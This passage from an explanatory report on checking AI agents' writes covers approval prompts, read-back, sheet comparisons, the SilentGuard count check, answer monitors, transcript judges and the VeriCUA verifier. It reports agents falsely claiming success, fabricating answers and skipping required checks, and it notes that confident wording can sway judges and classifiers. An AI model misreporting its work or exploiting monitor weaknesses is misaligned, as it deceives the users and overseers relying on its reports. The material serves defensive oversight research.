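The 43 missed defects don't give a general error rate, because the share of defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Reviewing code is also harder than comparing an order number, and participants were checking edits the agent had already made. The breakdown is more useful here than the total, because it shows that encouraging people to "check carefully" may only produce more checks of the wrong kind.

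The result of a useful check depends on whether the write is correct. If the user asks the agent whether it chose the right order, the agent may repeat its mistake. Comparing the amount with J. Patel's payment record would distinguish the order for 80 from the one for 150, if the user knows which payment the request was about.

### Whether to ask less often

Frequent prompts use up much of the time an agent is supposed to save. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point. Fewer prompts could also give users more time for each decision. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together, but still prompts the user about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup and interrupted the user less. However, reviewing changes together doesn't guarantee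 that the user will spot a bad one.

Standing approval removes the review. This reduces fatigue but, as Wang and colleagues warn, silently widens what the user trusts, so the rare wrong write also runs without the user seeing it. A long record of approvals isn't a good reason to turn this setting on automatically. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a considered preference.

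A calculation shows when asking less often would help. Let *s* be the share of wrong writes that the software shows to the user, and *d* the share of those that the user catches. Prompts stop a fraction *s* × *d* of all wrong writes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 writes, and 10 are wrong. The catch rates below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Prompts | Wrong writes shown | Share caught | Wrong writes stopped |
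|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time, with a tired user | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Ask about the most doubtful writes, with an attentive user | 100 | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| Ask about 100 writes chosen at random, with an attentive user | 100 | 1 on average | 60% | 0.6 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Showing users fewer approval prompts prevents more errors only if the software can identify the doubtful writes and users pay more attention to the prompts that remain. The software can't tell from the type of action whether the agent has the wrong record. Better signals would be a search that returns more than one match, such as two orders for J. Patel, or a row that has changed since the agent read it.

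It is less clear that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions for a second group of 44 people, who decided on the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Seeing fewer prompts did not visibly improve their decisions, but a session of 18 actions is probably too short to tire either group much.

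A third group, of 35 participants, set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". This reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than in the group that saw every prompt. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

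The experiment doesn't explain why people who wrote their own rules approved so often. They may have assumed that they had already dealt with the risky cases. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully random. The result still counts against the idea that writing the rules makes people better reviewers. Hardly anyone chose "always allow", so the experiment gives little information about it.

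Attention may also fade quickly when an agent performs well. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a user who has just approved a run of correct writes is less likely to catch an incorrect one.

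### Spotting a wrong row

None of the studies reviewed here measures how often people notice that a preview shows the wrong row. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues come closest, because participants approved or denied each action before it ran. Neither experiment asked participants to tell the intended record from a similar one.

People might approve a change to the wrong row less often than they approved bad proposals in those experiments, because a preview with an order number, a customer and an amount takes seconds to read, and users often know their own customers. They might also do so more often, because errors would be rarer. In the experiments, 7 of 18 or 6 of 12 proposals were bad, while a user of a reliable agent might approve hundreds of correct changes before seeing a wrong one.

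To measure how often users approve wrong writes, a study would need to have people review changes to records they know, over many prompts with only a few wrong rows among them. Some participants would see just a cell address, and others would see the order number and amount. The study would also need to count how often people rejected correct writes, since a person who denies everything catches every error. Until someone runs such a test, we can't use the 24% and 55% of unsafe actions that volunteers approved in Hossain and colleagues' experiment to estimate how often a user would approve order 1042 by mistake.

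## Checking the result after the write

After a write, code can read the data again to see whether the change is there. This check, known as read-back, doesn't depend on the agent's report or the application's success code. The errors it can find depend on what the code reads and what it compares the result with.

### Reading the cell or looking up the order

Suppose the agent correctly chooses order 1044 and works out that its status is in D5. A colleague then inserts a row above row 2, moving Lee Wong's order to row 5 and order 1044 to row 6. The agent writes "paid" to D5. If the harness reads D5 back, it gets "paid" and the check passes, although the agent has marked Lee Wong's order as paid. If the harness instead searches the "Order number" column for 1044, it finds the status "open" and detects the error.

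Reading a value back tests whether the application made the change the agent chose, but not whether that change was correct. Reading D5 uses the same address as the write, so it repeats any mistake in the address. Looking up the order number instead can reveal that the agent wrote to the wrong cell, but not that it chose the wrong order. If the agent chose order 1042 by mistake, looking up 1042 returns "paid" and the check passes.

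Reading a value back after writing it can leave many errors undetected. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, collected 1,350 runs in which agents filled in grids, such as a week's meal plan, by looking up a value for each square and storing it. The agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished. In 393 of those (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the application's response had confirmed, and reading the square again would have returned the same value. The benchmark lets its users set the difficulty, so 37% isn't an estimate for office work.

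In AppWorld, the same team checked 72 writes that the application had reported as successful, and all 72 had changed the database. Read-back would have found nothing wrong. Read-back is more useful when a connector returns "OK" after updating zero rows, because the unchanged data show that the response was false.

Agents often skip the check if nothing forces them to make it. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on an agent's actions, including a rule to read the same file after every write. Without the system, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, most often by writing without checking. In one task, the agent made only two calls, one to fetch experiment results and one to write them to a file. With the system, the agent broke no rules, as expected when the rules are enforced. But following the read-back rule doesn't prove that the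 agent wrote to the right file, because the agent reads the same file it wrote to.

The harness also has to check every field that the agent meant to fill, not just whether the record exists. Suppose the agent adds order 1046, for 90, and the application stores the order number but leaves the amount blank. A search for 1046 finds a row, but the sum over all six orders is still 610 instead of 700.

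### When the change takes time to appear

Some applications keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a read immediately after a write may reach a copy that doesn't have the change yet. For example, after an agent changes the status of order 1044 from "open" to "paid", the harness may still read "open" and report that the write failed, although "paid" will appear a few seconds later.

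*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* therefore lets a check return true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the harness waits and reads again. This is safer than treating a missing change as a failure, but someone still has to decide how long to wait before a missing change is evidence of failure.

The paper tested whether checking before a retry reduces repeated actions, using a small Gemini model in a simulation with two tasks. At the highest fault rate, agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs of one task and 76% of the other. When the harness checked first, agents repeated an action in 20% of runs of each task.

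In a separate comparison on one task, a harness that checked the result but never retried completed about 80% of runs. A harness that retried when the check found no change did about as well, at about 72%, while agents that retried without checking completed about 58%. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also create a duplicate.

A false report of failure can lead an agent to repeat its work. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had written to a database and replaced the application's success message with an error, while leaving the change in place. Another model then took over. When the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it received the original message. The error stated that no data had changed, so a vaguer message might have less effect. If a harness can't yet detect a change, it should therefore report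 the outcome as unknown rather than as a failure.

If the check finds an error, the harness has to decide how to tell the agent. Pakhomov and colleagues tested two ways in the grid-filling tasks, after an agent had stored a wrong value. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next squares ended up correct, compared with 51% with a neutral note. Rewriting the agent's history to show that it had stored the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the history no longer matched the grid, which still held the wrong value. For the Orders sheet, the harness should keep the original call in the agent's history and add a note that order 1044 is still "open" and order 1043 is now "paid".

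### Comparing the whole sheet before and after

Reading back one record can't show what else changed. Looking up order 1044 shows that the order is still open, but not that Lee Wong's order is now paid. The harness can detect such changes by saving a copy of the sheet just before the write and comparing it with the sheet afterwards.

The comparison needs a list of expected changes. For this request, the only change should be the status of order 1044, from "open" to "paid". The table shows how three checks handle different errors, assuming that the application shows changes immediately and nobody else edits the sheet between the first copy and the final read.

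| What happened | Read the written cell | Look up the chosen order | Compare the whole sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application reported success but changed nothing | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| "Paid" went to Lee Wong's order instead of 1044 | Passes | Finds it | Finds it and shows order 1043 |
| The agent chose order 1042 and changed it | Passes | Passes | Passes if the expected change also names 1042 |
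| The agent changed 1044 correctly but also marked Mia Cole's order as paid | Passes | Passes | Finds it |
| The agent changed 1044 correctly but replaced the total's formula with 610 | Passes | Passes | Finds it only if it compares formulas |

The comparison has to match rows by order number. If it compares cell addresses, inserting one row above row 2 makes every row below look different. It should also allow for formulas that recalculate, such as the total in C7 when the agent changes an amount.

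Comparing only values and formulas may not be enough. In some of Codex's workbooks in OfficeEditBench, a hidden tab became visible, and a comparison has to include tab visibility to detect that change.

In a shared sheet, the comparison also picks up edits by colleagues. If someone corrects J. Patel's amount while the agent is working, the correction looks like an unwanted change. Copying the sheet just before and just after the write reduces these false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. The harness shouldn't automatically reverse every unexpected change, because doing so could undo a colleague's work.

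### Checking a number against other counts

Looking up a record doesn't help much when the agent has written a calculated value. If a search for J. Patel's open orders ignores the customer filter and the agent writes an incorrect count of 5 into a report, reading the cell back will still return 5, so the check has to test the search.

SilentGuard, the harness that Dip and colleagues built to detect silent API failures, does this by asking the application for related counts. Let C be one condition in a search, let "rest" be all the others, and let F be the full search, which requires both. Every record that meets the rest either meets C or doesn't, so the two groups must add up:

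N(F) + N(rest and not C) = N(rest)

N is the number of records the application reports. In the search for J. Patel's open orders, C is "customer is J. Patel" and the rest is "status is open".

| Search | Filter works | Customer filter ignored |
|---|---|---|
| N(F): open orders from J. Patel | 2 | 5 |
| N(rest and not C): open orders from other customers | 3 | 5 |
| Sum of the two counts | 5 | 10 |
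| N(rest): all open orders | 5 | 5 |

If the customer filter works, the two counts add up to N(rest), since 2 + 3 = 5. If the application ignores the filter, the sum is 10 while N(rest) is 5, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, using two extra searches each time.

The identity can hold even when the count is wrong. Suppose the sheet also had an open order from J. Patelson, and the application matched any name beginning with "J. Patel". It would report three orders for J. Patel, three for everyone else and six in total. The numbers add up, but J. Patel has only two orders.

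The test can also fail when the agent's number is correct. If the application caps counts at 3, it correctly returns 2 for J. Patel and 3 for the other customers, but the test fails because it returns 3 instead of 5 for all open orders. Missing values and edits between the searches can also make the test fail.

### Warning the agent or withholding the number

When a check fails, the harness can warn the agent or withhold the result. Dip and colleagues compared these options on 36 tasks that asked how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. They built six faults into the catalogue, such as ignoring the last filter. Each fault recurred on every call, and the calls still returned a success code. The table shows the averages for seven open-weight models.

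| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault (%) | Range across models (%) | Correct answers without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 32–87 | 84.9 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1 | 19–87 | 86.3 |
| Warned the agent and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 0–59 | 83.5 |
| Withheld the number | 1.7 | 0–3.7 | 84.9 |

A warning alone made little difference. In a test with an earlier version of the check, agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the runs where they received a warning, although their stated confidence did fall, from 1.00 on tasks without faults to 0.43. Letting them answer "cannot be determined" helped much more, but one model was still wrong in 59% of runs. With a general prompt to be cautious and no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

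In SilentGuard, the harness rather than the model controls what happens after a failed check. The harness repeats the search once. If the check fails again, it removes the count from the response and notifies the agent that the count is unverified. It rejects a final answer that contains an unverified count, and after two rejections it returns "cannot be determined" as the answer.

Withholding results works only if the harness has good evidence. In another comparison, a judge model flagged suspect results and the harness withheld them. 70.8% of answers were still wrong when the judge wasn't given the extra counts. With the counts, withholding reduced wrong answers to 6.1%.

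SilentGuard also helped three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, reducing their average rate of wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. With a warning and permission to abstain instead, Sol was wrong in 2.3% of runs, Terra in 35.9% and Luna in 45.1%. When the researchers told the models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without faults also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The researchers ran these models on their employer's internal platform and can't release the logs, so others can't recount the results from them.

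SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by getting models to give no answer. When a fault was present, the seven open-weight models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs. They gave the correct count in 2.4%, down from 16.4% without the harness. This is still an improvement if the user would otherwise put a false number in a report, but they have to find the correct number another way.

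The 1.7% figure also applies only to faults that the count identity can detect. The researchers later wrote six new faults and tested the harness without a model. SilentGuard reduced wrong results from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults that kept the identity true. An alternative that tried to repair the count returned 79 correct results out of 216, compared with 41 for SilentGuard, but it returned 102 wrong ones, compared with 53. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

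Dip and colleagues list a similar check for writes, in which a later read must return what the caller wrote, but they didn't test it. Their results show that code can stop an agent from reporting a suspect count, but they don't establish that it can stop an agent from claiming a write that never happened. A harness could apply the same design to writes by rejecting an agent's claim that "order 1044 is now paid" until a lookup of 1044 returns "paid".

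### A monitor that compares answers with tool results

Some checks examine the agent's final answer instead of the application. Kaynar and colleagues, who studied what agents do when tools fail, built a monitor that reviews the agent's steps after an error appears and then tests the answer in four stages:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them is there.
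2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent received. This happens before any objection from the first stage, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

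An objection doesn't block the answer permanently. The agent gets one chance to revise it.

The monitor raised the share of correct answers in runs with a fault from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the researchers switched off the fourth stage, the code stages still achieved 54.7% correct answers and 13.4% fabrications. The monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised, and makes an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run. One agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less often with the monitor but also gave fewer correct answers.

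An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. This supports using code wherever the tool results contain something code can compare.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs, because it starts reviewing steps only after a visible error. The final checks can't detect missing rows either, so they would confirm the wrong total of 400 for the Orders sheet.

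### Judges that read the transcript

A company could also have a language model read the transcript of each run and decide whether the agent's claim of success is true. Advani tested this on the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench and measured it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false claim of success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

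For example, suppose a detector scores two false successes at 0.9 and 0.4, and three real successes at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false success with a real one. The false success has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five different prompts, and gave some judges the full task specification. None scored above 0.65, while a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, but false successes contain such messages too. All five models are older, so the result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

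Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in the judge's test could find only about a fifth of the false successes. The proportion of false successes doesn't affect AUROC in this way, so the AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.83 are a fairer comparison.

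The classifier isn't reliable enough to work alone either. Half the runs it flagged were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the best version scored only about 0.69. It also learns the typical wording of false claims, which agents can change. In a small test, rewriting the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style changed the verdict in 20 to 25% of cases for both the judges and the classifier. The classifier could help a company choose which runs a person should check, but it can't confirm that a particular order is paid.

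### A verifier that inspects the data

A model can judge an agent's work better if it can inspect the application itself. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier that runs after an agent has finished. The verifier turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements, then looks for evidence in files, databases and the screen. In the Android tests, it could also compare the stored data with a copy from before the run. The agent's claim that it has finished can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that a requirement is met.

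The table compares VeriCUA with a model that judges a recording of the run and a model that writes a program to check the result. A false acceptance is a failed run that the checker accepts as successful.

| Test environment | Judge: false acceptances (%) | Generated program: false acceptances (%) | VeriCUA: false acceptances (%) | VeriCUA: runs with a verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4 | 16.9 | 7.7 | 82 |
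| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9 | 25.9 | 13.9 | 78 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 70 |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. Like SilentGuard, it reached that rate partly by declining to give a verdict on some runs. It accepted 88% of the successful runs in AndroidWorld but only 60% in ScienceBoard, so a user would have to recheck a lot of correct work. In AndroidWorld, the verifier reached more verdicts when it could read stored data as well as the screen, without accepting more failed runs.

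Such a verifier could sometimes catch a write to the wrong record, because Sun and colleagues derive the requirements from the user's words rather than the agent's call. If the user asks for "J. Patel's order for 150" and the agent changes order 1042, the verifier can find that the order for 150 is still open. If the user says only "J. Patel's order", the verifier can't determine from the instruction which of the two orders to look up.

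### Undoing a wrong write

When a check finds an error in a single cell, the harness can write the old value back if it saved that value beforehand. To correct the misplaced write to Lee Wong's order, it should find order 1043 by its number, check that the status is still "paid", and change it to "open". If a colleague has since changed the status to "cancelled", restoring "open" would introduce a new error.

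Google Sheets also keeps a version history, so a user can restore an earlier version of the file. Restoring is useful after an agent has damaged many cells, but it reverts the whole file. If the agent marks the wrong order as paid at 10:05 and a colleague raises Mia Cole's order from 60 to 90 at 10:20, restoring the 10:04 version corrects the status but also changes Mia Cole's order back to 60 and lowers the total from 640 to 610. Copying only the affected value from the old version avoids this.

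With soft deletion, an application hides a deleted item for a while before erasing it. Google Drive, for example, keeps deleted files in its trash for 30 days. The protection may depend on how the agent deletes something. Railway's 48-hour delay applied to deletions made through its website, but not to the API call that deleted PocketOS's database. The user also has to notice the mistake before the item is erased, which is less likely when the failure is silent.

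Drafts avoid the need for undo by delaying the effect until the user approves it. For example, an agent can save an email without sending it, or put "paid" in a separate "Proposed status" column. Like a confirmation preview, a draft protects the user only if they read it before approving it.

None of these methods reverses effects that have already occurred outside the application, such as an automatic receipt that has reached the customer. Gmail lets a user cancel a message only during a short delay before it goes out. If a colleague has shipped Lee Wong's goods because the sheet listed the order as paid, correcting the cell doesn't bring them back. It also doesn't alert a manager who has cut a budget because a report showed the total as 400 instead of 610.

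The company can reduce this risk by holding the receipt until a lookup of order 1044 returns "paid". But if the agent chose order 1042 by mistake, the lookup will also check 1042, and the receipt will still go out.
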